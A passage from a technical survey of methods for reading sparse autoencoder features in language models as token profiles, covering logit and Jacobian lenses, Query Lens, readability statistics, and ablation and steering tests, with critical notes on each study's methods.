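where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The mean covers 100 prompts and, within each, all positions $t$ and all later or equal positions $t'$. *U-Space* (2026) points out that the logit lens amounts to putting the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$. For a sparse feature, the corrected logit weight would be $u_w \cdot J_\ell f_{\text{dec}}$, leaving normalisation aside.

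The lens is closer to a causal account than the tuned lens is, because it measures how the final vector responds to a change. But it includes effects on later positions, so *Silent Alarm* warns against reading its output as a prediction of the next token. A high score may mean that the model could use the word later. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that the derivative of normalisation depends on the context, so averaging Jacobians of the residual stream isn't the same as averaging the effects on the logits.

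Once fitted, either lens gives each feature the same profile on every prompt. But the profile no longer comes from weights alone, and fitting on a different set of prompts could change it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) calls this dependence *corpus conditionality*. Averaging can also misstate a feature's effect. In the example with " said", each unit of the feature's activation changes the logit by 2.3 when the later feature is off and by $2.3 - 3.2 = -0.9$ when it is on. If the later feature is on in half of the sample, the average is +0.7, which is too small for one half of the texts and has the wrong sign for the other. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages within each. That could separate the two cases, but the feature would then have eight profiles.

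### Query Lens

*Query Lens* applies derivatives directly to sparse features, on both the input and output sides. For the output profile, it starts with the feature's decoder vector. At each later module in order, it computes how the module's output would respond to a small change along the current vector, and adds that response to the vector. After the last layer, it applies the unembedding matrix. This gives the sum over all the paths without computing them separately, so even a feature with 69 billion paths needs only one pass through the layers.

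For the input profile, the method carries the encoder vector back down to the embeddings in the same way. To find the replacement for the current token $x$ that would best match the resulting direction, it ranks each candidate $t$ by the dot product of that direction with $(e_t - e_x)/\lVert e_t - e_x \rVert$. The method differentiates the feature's activation before its threshold, because after the threshold a feature that is off has a derivative of zero, which would give no information. The equations follow a single position's vector and have no term for a word elsewhere in the sentence, so as written they wouldn't represent a feature that needs "don't" before "stop".

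The researchers sampled 100 features from each layer of GPT-2 small and from each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma-3 models and Alibaba's Qwen-3-1.7B. Each method produced a list of its top 25 tokens for each feature. For the *input score*, they took the most strongly activating token from each of at least 20 sentences and calculated the share of these tokens that were on the list. For the *output score*, they amplified the feature on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that", found the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking, and calculated the share that were on the list. The table gives both scores in percent (input / output).

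| Profile | GPT-2 small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-embedding scores | 7.8 / 4.3 | 0.7 / 1.8 | 1.7 / 3.3 | 1.9 / 4.4 |
| Logit weights | 11.7 / 12.6 | 2.1 / 6.1 | 1.0 / 7.8 | 3.6 / 8.3 |
| Tuned lens | 8.2 / 12.0 | 2.2 / 5.4 | 1.0 / 7.8 | 3.6 / 8.1 |
| TokenChange (activation 10) | 31.4 / 12.7 | 10.1 / 9.7 | 9.3 / 8.4 | 14.2 / 8.9 |
| *Query Lens*, encoder | 39.3 / 2.0 | 21.8 / 1.4 | 14.1 / 1.5 | 21.7 / 0.6 |
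| *Query Lens*, decoder | 26.4 / 15.2 | 10.3 / 10.6 | 8.6 / 9.3 | 11.7 / 9.4 |

De-embedding scores do poorly in the input results. In the three newer models, fewer than 2% of the tokens that most strongly activate a feature are on its de-embedding list. Following the encoder vector back through the layers raises this to between 14% and 22%, but some of the gain may come from a change in how tokens are ranked rather than from indirect paths. The new method divides by the length of each token difference, while the de-embedding baseline uses ordinary dot products, which favour long token vectors. No baseline combines the direct path with the new ranking, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

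The gains on the output side are much smaller. In GPT-2, the method finds on average 3.8 of the 25 promoted tokens, compared with 3.1 for logit weights. In Gemma-3-1B, the figures are 2.3 and 2.0. The confidence intervals for the two methods overlap in both Gemma-3-1B and Qwen. The test is also strict because it ranks tokens by how many places they climb, so a token already near the top can hardly count, even if the feature makes it far more probable.

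The pattern was mostly the same on transcoders for three Qwen-3 models. Input scores, which had ranged from 0.2% to 5.2%, rose to between 11% and 15%. Output scores also rose in all three models, but TokenChange scored slightly higher in the largest one.

The lists also became more coherent. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated each list from 0 to 10 by how many of its tokens fitted one theme. Average ratings for output lists rose from 4.9 to 6.0 in GPT-2 and from 5.1 to 7.0 in Qwen. For a first-layer GPT-2 feature, the direct list begins with " resil" and "soDeliveryDate", while the new one has "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". An average of 6 still means that only about half of a typical list fits its theme.

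The researchers also propose that each later layer reads features through its own small set of directions, which could explain why the unembedding matrix misses so much. For each pair of layers in GPT-2 small, they fitted a rank-64 matrix that predicts the later layer's response from a feature's decoder vector. On features held out from the fitting, the matrices explained 57% of the response's squared length, so a 64-dimensional part of the decoder vector predicts much of the response. The rest of the evidence is less convincing. The column spaces of two matrices overlapped by 0.57 on average when they shared a destination layer and by 0.15 otherwise, where 1 would mean identical spaces. But a matrix's column space contains its outputs, so the overlap shows that each layer writes its responses to similar directions and is little evidence of which directions it reads.

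This method isn't input-invariant either, because it computes derivatives on about 33,000 tokens of text. With three samples of text for GPT-2, the lists had an average overlap of 0.85 for encoders and 0.89 for decoders (tokens on all three lists divided by tokens on any of them). The researchers take this as evidence that the lists describe the feature and not the sample. The overlap does show that 33,000 tokens are enough for a stable result, but a stable average can still hide large differences between sentences, as with the +0.7 for " said".

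### The direct path's share, layer by layer

None of these experiments measures what fraction of a feature's effect takes the direct path. A researcher could amplify a feature while holding the outputs of all later layers at their original values, then divide the change in the logits by the change when those layers respond normally. But this ratio would be hard to interpret when paths cancel. In the example with " said", the direct effect is +6.9 and the total is −2.7, so the direct share is −256%.

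The closest available evidence comes from *Query Lens*, which studies Gemma-3-1B, a model with 26 layers. For 100 features in each of four layers, the paper compares output scores from the direct path alone, from the direct path plus all paths through one later module, and from all paths. It also measures how much the result varies with the text, on a scale where 0 means it never changes and values near 1 mean it depends almost entirely on context. The direct path scores 0 on this scale by definition.

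| Layer | Direct path | Plus one-module paths | All paths | Variation, one-module | Variation, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 0.13 | 0.20 |

At layer 7, logit weights identify almost none of the tokens a feature promotes. Adding indirect paths helps, but the result is still poor. By layer 17 the direct path does nearly as well as the alternatives, and at layer 22, with three layers left, it has the highest score. With 100 features per layer, differences of a point or two could be chance, but the rise from 1.0% to 18.3% is much too large to be.

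Longer paths add little in this test. For a layer-7 feature, the direct path and the 36 paths through one module score as well as all 69 billion together. The researchers attribute this to the extra variation between contexts. They support the explanation with a simplified model in which each of $m$ modules multiplies the signal by $1 + J$, where the values of $J$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Including all paths then multiplies the variance of the result, relative to one-module paths, by

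$$\frac{(1+\sigma^2)^m - 1}{m\,\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.3 for six modules and 8.3 for 36. The paper claims that the factor exceeds 1 for any mean, but this is false when the mean is clearly negative. For example, the factor is 0.3 for two modules with a mean of −0.5 and the same variance. So if later layers tend to erase what a feature writes, the long paths can make the estimate less variable.

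The best method also differs between features in the same layer. Choosing the best of the three methods for each feature after seeing the scores would add 1.3 to 3.2 points to the score of the best single method. Some of that gain is luck, because picking the highest of three noisy scores favors scores that noise has raised.

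## Which features have readable token profiles

A list of top tokens helps name a feature only if the tokens have something recognisable in common. The three views differ partly over how often that happens. A single layer's SAE often has more than 16,000 features, too many to read one by one, so researchers have looked for statistics that separate readable profiles from noise.

### The shape of a feature's logit weights

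In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin used the whole distribution of a feature's logit weights, not only the highest weights. They studied SAE features from the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. For most features, the weights form a rough bell curve with some outliers, and the most promoted tokens are often related words. The most suppressed tokens usually have no theme.

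To find features that depart from this pattern, they computed three statistics. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how far apart the feature pushes tokens in general. If $s_w$ is the logit weight of token $w$, $\bar{s}$ the mean weight and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, the other two are

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w \left(\frac{s_w - \bar{s}}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w \left(\frac{s_w - \bar{s}}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

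Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the promoted side. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and grows when a few tokens have extreme weights. Adding the same number to every logit changes none of these statistics, so the arbitrary zero does not affect them.

A single token can greatly increase kurtosis. In GPT-2's vocabulary, one token 30 standard deviations above the mean adds $30^4/50{,}257 \approx 16$ to the kurtosis but only about 0.5 to the skewness. A feature that gives one weight to the 33,135 tokens that begin with a space and another weight to the remaining third of the vocabulary has a kurtosis of only about 1.5. Its skewness is +0.67 if it promotes the smaller group and −0.67 if it promotes the larger one.

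Bloom and Lin describe four types of feature, most of them modelled on types of neuron that Gurnee and colleagues had found earlier.

| Type | Statistics | What the feature promotes or suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | Very high kurtosis, low standard deviation | Promotes one or a few tokens, such as closing brackets or quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skewness, standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 | Promotes a set, such as digits, words in capitals or one verb form |
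| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skewness, low kurtosis | Splits the vocabulary in two by leading space or capital letter |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Suppresses a set of tokens |

A list of ten tokens can fail to show what a partition feature does. The meaning of feature 4467 isn't obvious from its Neuronpedia page, but plotting its logit weights separately for tokens with and without a leading space shows that it promotes those without one. Bloom and Lin weren't sure that suppression features are a separate type. The example with two weights supports their doubt, because the sign of its skewness depends only on which group is larger. They didn't count how many features belong to each type, so their results don't show how common readable profiles are.

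### Testing for a particular set of tokens

A researcher who already suspects what a feature promotes can test this more directly. Bloom and Lin adapted the test from biology, where it shows whether a group of genes is unusually active. The researcher chooses a set of tokens that the feature is expected to promote, ranks the vocabulary by logit weight, and goes down the list, adding to a running total at each token in the set and subtracting at each token outside it. With the usual step sizes, the total ends at zero, and the score is the furthest it gets from zero. Suppose three of ten tokens are names, so that each name adds 1/3 and each other token subtracts 1/7. If the names rank first, second and fourth, the total reaches 0.86. If they rank third, sixth and ninth, it never gets more than 0.29 from zero.

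Bloom and Lin tested whether the 5,000 most skewed features promote sets of tokens such as those in capitals, verb forms and common first names. The test showed that feature 89 promotes tokens in capitals much more generally than its top ten tokens suggest, which point only to pairs of capital letters after a space. Feature 5382 had the highest score overall, for verbs ending in "-ing". It didn't promote "Viking" or "String", which the part-of-speech tagger had wrongly labelled as verbs, so the feature was more accurate than the tagger in these cases.

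High scores can also mislead. Feature 2896 scored well for boys' names, but it promotes male terms in general, including "Mr", and the tokens it suppresses most are mostly female terms. It often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his". Feature 18206 does promote girls' names, but it also fires on them, most strongly on the second half of a name that the tokenizer has split, such as "ole" in "Carole". Because GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, it isn't clear whether the list of promoted tokens shows what the feature predicts or the tokens it fires on.

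The test finds only sets that somebody thought of in advance. Bloom and Lin also didn't calculate significance levels or correct for testing thousands of features against several sets, so their scores are a way to find candidates for closer study.

### Counting coherent profiles

Liu and Deng tried to count readable profiles in every layer of three models. They started with 23 statistics and kept three that correlate only moderately with each other. A feature counts as *semantic* if it passes a cutoff on all three.

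*Levenshtein similarity* compares the spelling of the top ten tokens. For each pair, it divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one token into the other by the length of the longer token, then subtracts the result from 1. "Freezer" and "freezing" are three edits apart, which gives $1 - 3/8 = 0.625$. "Ice" and "cold" score 0 although their meanings are related. The second criterion, the average cosine similarity of the ten tokens' embeddings, can detect such pairs.

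The third is the entropy of the top 100 scores after a softmax turns them into proportions $p_i$:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy is 0 if one token has the entire score and $\ln 100 \approx 4.605$ if all 100 tokens have equal scores. A semantic feature should have low entropy, meaning that its scores concentrate on a few tokens.

None of the three statistics has a natural gap between readable and unreadable features. Liu and Deng therefore set each cutoff at the median for one layer and applied it to every other layer of the same model. They took the median from the layer two-thirds of the way up for output profiles and from an early layer for input profiles. The table gives the percentage of features that passed, averaged over layers, with cutoffs at the median and at looser and stricter percentiles.

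| Model | Output: loose / median / strict | Input: loose / median / strict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4 / 24.0 / 9.9 | 48.8 / 24.7 / 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5 / 25.6 / 10.0 | 44.9 / 25.2 / 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 / 20.8 / 6.9 | 12.5 / 8.9 / 3.2 |

About a quarter of Gemma's features pass all three criteria, but this fraction mostly reflects the choice of the median as the cutoff and doesn't show that a quarter of the features are readable. At the layer that sets the cutoffs, half of the features pass each criterion by definition. An eighth would pass all three if the criteria were independent, and half would if the same features passed each criterion.

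The cutoffs are also stricter in some models than in others. For output profiles, the entropy cutoff is 0.55 in Gemma-2-9B, equivalent to an even split between about 1.7 tokens, and 2.91 in Llama-3.1-8B, equivalent to about 18 tokens. A Llama feature can therefore pass with a much less concentrated profile. Its top tokens can also be less similar to each other, with an average cosine similarity of just over 0.09, compared with 0.33 in Gemma-2-9B.

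On the input side, the entropy criterion hardly tests for concentration. Its cutoff in Gemma-2-9B is 4.60496, almost exactly the maximum of $\ln 100$. When scores are nearly equal, the entropy falls below this maximum by about half their variance, so a standard deviation of 0.02 among the top 100 scores is enough to pass. Liu and Deng don't normalise the encoder vector, so a longer vector spreads the scores further apart and passes more easily, regardless of its tokens. Input-side coherence therefore depends mainly on spelling and embedding similarity.

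To check the classification, they had Llama-3-70B classify whether each feature's top five tokens had one coherent meaning, using 1,000 features that passed all three criteria and 1,000 that failed all three at each of eight layers. Llama's labels matched the criteria with the average kappa of 0.83 mentioned earlier, and kappa was at least 0.80 for each model and type of profile. This is good agreement, but the test was easier because it left out features with mixed results. The table counts a feature as unreadable even if it fails only one criterion. Llama also labeled as coherent about 14% of the Gemma-2-9B output profiles that failed all three criteria, so the criteria miss some readable lists.

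### Readability by depth

Changing the cutoffs affects the overall percentages more than the differences between layers. When Liu and Deng varied the cutoffs for output profiles from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the pattern across layers had a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the original. Input profiles were less stable, with correlations as low as 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B.

In both Gemma models, output readability is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Input readability follows much the same pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, input profiles are mostly readable only in the early layers, and almost none are readable after the first third of the network. The share of readable output profiles starts near zero and increases with depth to more than half in the last layer. Around layer 11 of 32, less than 1% of features have a readable input or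 output profile.

Tied embeddings could explain the difference. Gemma ties them and its features have similar encoder and decoder vectors, so an early feature that detects "ice" also tends to promote it. The left side of Gemma's U-shape therefore probably consists of features that recognise tokens, and the right side of features that predict them. Llama's output profiles are computed with a separate unembedding matrix, where an early feature's vector may not match any particular group of tokens. If this is right, the tokens that an early Gemma feature promotes can indicate what activates it but reveal little about its effect.

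However, the comparison includes only one model with untied embeddings, Llama, and its SAEs come from Llama Scope, while the Gemma SAEs come from Google's Gemma Scope. Llama Scope uses a different activation function and has twice as many features per layer. The similarity between encoder and decoder vectors depends on the SAE's training as well as on the language model. Separating these causes would require training SAEs in the same way on models that differ only in whether they tie their embeddings.

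There is other evidence that the choice of SAE affects such counts. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that fire on a single word and its variants. They found that the share of such features was 46 times as high in Gemma-2-9B as in Llama-3.1-8B. But they say their detection method fails on the Llama Scope SAEs because converting them to a different activation function changes their activations.

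Cho and colleagues found very few single-word features even in GPT-2 small: 364 out of 294,912, or 0.12%. They report 1.48% because they divide the total from all layers by the number of features in one layer. Under their strict definition, one word must account for at least 60% of a feature's 20 strongest activations, and the second-strongest activation must be at least 30% below the strongest. A feature that fired equally strongly on every occurrence of a word would apparently fail the second condition.

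For 89% of these features, the most promoted token was also the one that activated the feature most, compared with 12% of other features. That fits the idea that single-word features have the clearest profiles, but 91% of them are in layer 0. In these GPT-2 SAEs, "layer 0" means the residual stream before any layer has run, which contains only the token's embedding and a position vector. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and output logits, so a feature that reconstructs a word's embedding will naturally have that word at the top of its output profile.

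Language-specific features make it easier to see when a profile doesn't match the feature's input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) studied SAEs on the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B, with text in 15 languages. They selected features that were active in at least 98% of examples in one language and on more than 10% of its tokens, but less than half as often in any other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified, mostly in middle and late layers.

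Andrylie and colleagues multiplied the decoder vectors by the unembedding matrix and found that features in deeper layers increasingly promoted words and word endings from the language each feature was specific to. Features in shallower layers tended to promote generic tokens, often English or a mixture of languages. So a shallow feature can be highly specific to a language without its logit weights showing which one. These results come from top-ten token lists for selected features, with no count of how many lists matched the feature's language.

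Llama 3.2 1B complicates the explanation based on tied embeddings. It ties them, unlike Llama-3.1-8B, but its shallow features still don't promote clear groups of tokens. The type of SAE may matter, since the SAEs for this model reconstruct only an MLP's output, which needn't resemble any token.

Some features can't be described naturally as a list of words, whatever layer they are in. For example, two English features in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B fire on different styles of text, one on conversation and storytelling and the other on formal or factual writing. Their token profiles might hint at this difference, for example by including filler words, but the passages that activate them show it much more clearly.

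### Removing features with readable profiles

To test whether coherent output profiles matter for the model's output, Liu and Deng removed features and measured the effect on each feature's most promoted token. They sampled 100 semantic features at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most strongly, cut the text off at the token where the activation peaks, and compared the next-token logits with and without the feature.

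The median change in the token's logit was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. In Gemma it stayed around 1 from layer 5 to layer 25, then rose to 7.1 at layer 40. A drop of 0.8 would divide the token's odds relative to an unaffected token by about 2.2, and a drop of 7.1 by more than 1,200.

For comparison, they removed a feature that had failed all three criteria. It came from the same layer, was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. Removing it changed the logit by a median of only 0.02 to 0.13. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

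These differences are large, but the comparison favours the semantic features in two ways. First, Liu and Deng measured both effects on the semantic feature's top token. A comparison feature might have little effect on that token but strongly affect others, including its own top token. Second, they matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activations, and removing a feature subtracts its decoder vector multiplied by its activation. The semantic feature was at its strongest, while the comparison feature only had to be active. If the semantic feature's activation is 50 and the comparison feature's is 5, removing the semantic feature subtracts a vector ten times as long.

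They also used the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how much each removal changed the probabilities of the entire vocabulary. This avoids having to choose a particular token. The medians were 0.016 to 0.38 for semantic features and at most 0.005 for the others. The difference in activation could still explain much of this gap.

The published figures are absolute changes, so they don't show how often removing a feature lowered its top token's score, as the profile predicts, rather than raised it. Later layers also respond to the removal, so the experiment measures the total effect, not just the direct effect. The two should be close in Gemma's last layers, but at layer 5 most of the measured change could come through later layers.

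Liu and Deng did not run a corresponding test for input profiles. They acknowledge that setting a feature to zero can't confirm what it reads, because this removes what it writes. They offer Llama's agreement as independent support, but that only shows the tokens look coherent. The direct test is to run the model on high-scoring tokens and see whether the feature fires, as WeightLens does. The high input readability in some layers needs this check because *Query Lens* found that de-embedding lists contain few of the tokens that activate features most strongly.

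### Unreadable features that redirect attention

A feature may have an incoherent token profile because its main effect is on where the next layer attends. An attention head compares positions by multiplying the current vector by a *query* matrix and the vectors at other positions by a *key* matrix, then taking dot products. Liu and Deng put decoder vectors through the same matrices. If $q_i$ is feature $i$'s query vector and $k_j$ is feature $j$'s key vector, the score between them is

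$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions in each. A softmax over all features $j$ then shows which features would attract the attention of a position that contains only feature $i$.

A feature counts as a *query specialist* if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its simulated attention goes to ten features. On average over layers, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, compared with 40% in Gemma-2-2B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. A feature counts as a *key hub* if the ten features that attend to it most direct, on average, more than 25% of their attention to it. Only 6%, 3% and 1% of features in these models, respectively, are key hubs.

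The simulation differs greatly from real text, where a head divides its attention between positions and each position has many active features. Liu and Deng therefore also tested specialists by ablation. Removing a query specialist changed the chosen head's attention pattern more than removing a comparison feature did, by a median ratio of 43 to 2,161 depending on the layer. For key hubs, the ratios were 9 to 37. The comparison features were again matched for decoder length but not activation. Removing a key hub changed the average attention from later positions by only about 0.001.

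In Gemma, features without semantic profiles tend to have higher attention scores in most layers, although the two groups overlap considerably. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, features with readable *input* profiles can have the higher scores. Features there may often both recognise a token and guide attention, since attention from later positions has to locate the token. So a researcher can't assume that an unreadable feature is unimportant, or that a readable profile covers everything a feature does.

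### Using features of the unembedding matrix instead of tokens

Some profiles may be hard to read because vocabulary tokens don't match meanings one to one. "Bug" has one unembedding vector for both insects and software errors, so a list with "bug" at the top doesn't show which sense the feature promotes. "London" and its Chinese equivalent name the same city but have separate vectors, and lists of translations like these score lower on the spelling criterion.

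*Sparse Readout Prism* addresses this by training an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix. It approximates each token's vector as a combination of shared directions $d_i$:

$$u_w = m + \sum_i c_{w,i}\, d_i + r_w.$$

Here $m$ is the average row, $c_{w,i}$ is how much of direction $i$ token $w$ uses, and $r_w$ is the error. In the main experiments, each token uses at most 256 directions. The method then splits the logits of a hidden state into contributions from these directions. On the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens in Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 above "insect". The directions account for +20.43 of this and the error for −0.06, and the largest contributions come from directions related to software defects.

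The researchers applied the method to hidden states, but the algebra also works for a sparse feature's decoder vector:

$$u_w \cdot f_{\text{dec}} = m \cdot f_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i c_{w,i}\,(d_i \cdot f_{\text{dec}}) + r_w \cdot f_{\text{dec}}.$$

One could list the directions $d_i$ with the highest $d_i \cdot f_{\text{dec}}$ instead of the tokens with the highest logit weights. A feature for software errors and one for insects might both promote "bug", but they should match different directions.

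The directions carry information about word senses. For 20 ambiguous words, the researchers chose the eight directions whose contributions best distinguished each sense in training examples. On new sentences in Qwen3.5-2B, these directions identified the right sense with 90% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over senses), compared with 41% when the training labels were shuffled. A simple classifier that used the whole hidden state reached 96%.

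Shared directions can also connect different tokens. The researchers fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. In Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with at most 10% for two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language. In about 60% of the cases where the English and Chinese lenses differed, the same direction contributed most to both top tokens. When Qwen3.5-9B had to name the capital of the UK, one lens gave "London" and the other gave its Chinese name, and the same direction contributed most to both. A multilingual feature whose token list looks like a jumble of scripts might have a simple profile when described by these shared directions.

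But the approximation isn't always accurate. Across 8,009 logit differences in six models, the median error was 10% of the original difference. Depending on the model, between 19% and 28% of the reconstructed differences had the wrong sign or were off by at least half. Replacing the unembedding matrix of Gemma-4-E2B with its reconstruction preserved the top token for only 33% of hidden states.

The directions also change with the dictionary's size and random starting point, so two researchers could divide the same logit weight differently. They depend on English text as well as the weights, because the training loss includes a term for the top token's logit on that text. Each direction's label is also a list of tokens, made up of the vocabulary items that use the direction most. Splitting an unreadable list of promoted tokens into these directions may therefore produce several shorter lists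 that also need interpreting.

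## Whether promoted tokens predict the effects of removal and steering

A feature's list of promoted tokens can be used to predict the effects of removing or amplifying the feature. If " freezer" and " chilled" are at the top, removing the feature should make those tokens less likely, and amplifying it should make them more likely. Researchers can test this by changing the feature's activation and running the rest of the model.

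### What removal and amplification measure

*Ablation* sets a feature's activation $z$ to zero, which subtracts $z f_{\text{dec}}$ from the residual stream, to test whether the model relied on the feature in a text where it was active. *Steering* adds a multiple of $f_{\text{dec}}$, often much more than the feature contributes on ordinary text, to test whether the feature can make certain words more likely, even in a text where it played no part. Steering with a feature might make those words more likely even if ablating it has little effect, for instance because other features promote the same words.

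Later layers respond to both removal and steering, so the measured effect combines the direct path with all the indirect ones. Holding those layers' outputs and the final normalisation at their original values would isolate the direct path. Removing the feature would then change each token's logit by $-z\, s_w/\sigma$, where $s_w$ is the logit weight. This frozen effect always agrees with the token profile because both come from the same dot product, so testing whether the profile predicts the model's behaviour requires the total effect. Subtracting the frozen effect from the total gives the later layers' contribution.

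The effect of steering also depends on its strength. In the earlier example with " said", an activation of 3 raised the token's logit by 1.3 when the opposing later feature started 1.0 short of its threshold. An activation of 6 would lower it by 1.4. That calculation ignores normalisation. Each layer normalises its input, so its output can't grow indefinitely, while the added vector can. With strong enough steering, the direct effect should therefore exceed any opposing effect from later layers, and the model will produce the promoted tokens whatever the feature normally does. This makes success at extreme strength weak evidence about the feature's ordinary role.

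For reasons like these, a measured effect is specific to a particular edit and a particular output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues that, when researchers use scores to find the features behind a behaviour, a feature more strongly associated with the behaviour does not necessarily have a larger effect when edited.

### Input features and output features

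In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov tested promoted tokens on 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they compared the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights to the feature's inputs and effects.

The *input score*, which *Query Lens* also uses, is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. Here, those tokens come from 20 to 100 sentences. Since the list comes from logit weights and not de-embedding scores, the input score measures how often the tokens that most strongly activate a feature are also tokens it supposedly promotes.

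For the *output score*, the model reads "In my experience," while the researchers raise the feature's activation by ten times that of the strongest feature on the prompt. They then find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions, and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

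Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so this formula keeps 99.6% of the probability of even the 1,000th-ranked token. The original value is also close to zero on a neutral prompt, so the output score nearly equals the steered probability of the most likely listed token. A feature that made a token 100,000 times as likely, by raising its probability from one in a billion to one in ten thousand, would score only 0.0001.

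In the first half of both models, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it's the other way round, and in the layers between, both scores are low. Individual features rarely score high on both. Across all layers, about 60% of features have an output score below 0.01, so even strong amplification leaves all 20 promoted tokens with a probability of around 1% or less. Some of those tokens may be implausible after "In my experience,", and testing a single prompt can't rule that out.

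A layer-8 feature shows how a promoted-token list can describe a feature's input instead of its effect. Its top tokens are all forms of "primary", and it fires on that word, with an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Under strong steering the model writes "school" over and over, apparently because later layers treat the feature as a sign that "primary" has just occurred and predict what usually follows. By contrast, a layer-22 feature whose top tokens are forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering makes the model write about a girl's hair.

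The few features that score high on both can behave like the "primary" feature. One in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering produces "lenses", which is further down. This counts as a success because any of the 20 listed tokens qualifies under the output score, which therefore doesn't test whether the order of the list is right.

Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score identifies features that are good for steering. They had the model continue 50 neutral openings by 20 tokens each, chose the best steering strength for each feature, and counted how often listed tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size gave no significant gain. Depth explains only part of this gain, since late-layer features averaged about 0.8 before selection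 and also reached 1.1 to 1.4 after it. Because the output score and the count use the same 20 listed tokens, the result shows that an effect on the next token carries over to longer text, but not that the text expresses the intended concept.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check. A language model gives each text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it includes a given concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. The final score is their harmonic mean. The test used 500 concepts in each of two layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, with one SAE feature per concept.

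| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement when they compare their selected features with AxBench's published scores. Compared with their own rerun, selection improves the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. Even these factors may overstate the improvement, because dropping a feature also drops its concept, so the selected features are tested on a smaller and possibly easier set of concepts than the other methods are.

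This gain isn't evidence that logit weights alone can identify good features for steering. The weights supplied a list of tokens for every feature, but researchers had to run the model to find out which lists matched its output. There may be a better way to use that run than checking for the listed tokens. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports higher steering scores on three models when researchers select features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its predictions, rather than by the output score.

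### Removing single-token features

The profile should work best for features that fire on a single word, because there is little doubt about which token to test. Cho and colleagues looked for such features among 3.9 million from six models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They compared three families of SAEs: Gemma Scope grouped with the GPT-2 SAEs, Llama Scope, and community-made BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest activations across a batch of text.

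In the GPT-2 SAEs, a single-token feature's decoder vector has an average cosine similarity of 0.674 with the embedding of the token that activates it most, compared with 0.392 for other features. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, so this is largely the same alignment that makes the most activating token also the most promoted one for 89% of single-token features.

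For the ablations, Cho and colleagues used a different method to choose features, based only on weights. They compared each decoder vector with all the input embeddings and took the closest token as the feature's target. A feature qualified if its similarity to the target was above 0.2 and the relative gap between the target and the second-closest token was in the top 1% for that layer. The target should also be near the top of the promoted tokens in the Gemma models, which tie their embeddings, but not necessarily in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a separate unembedding matrix.

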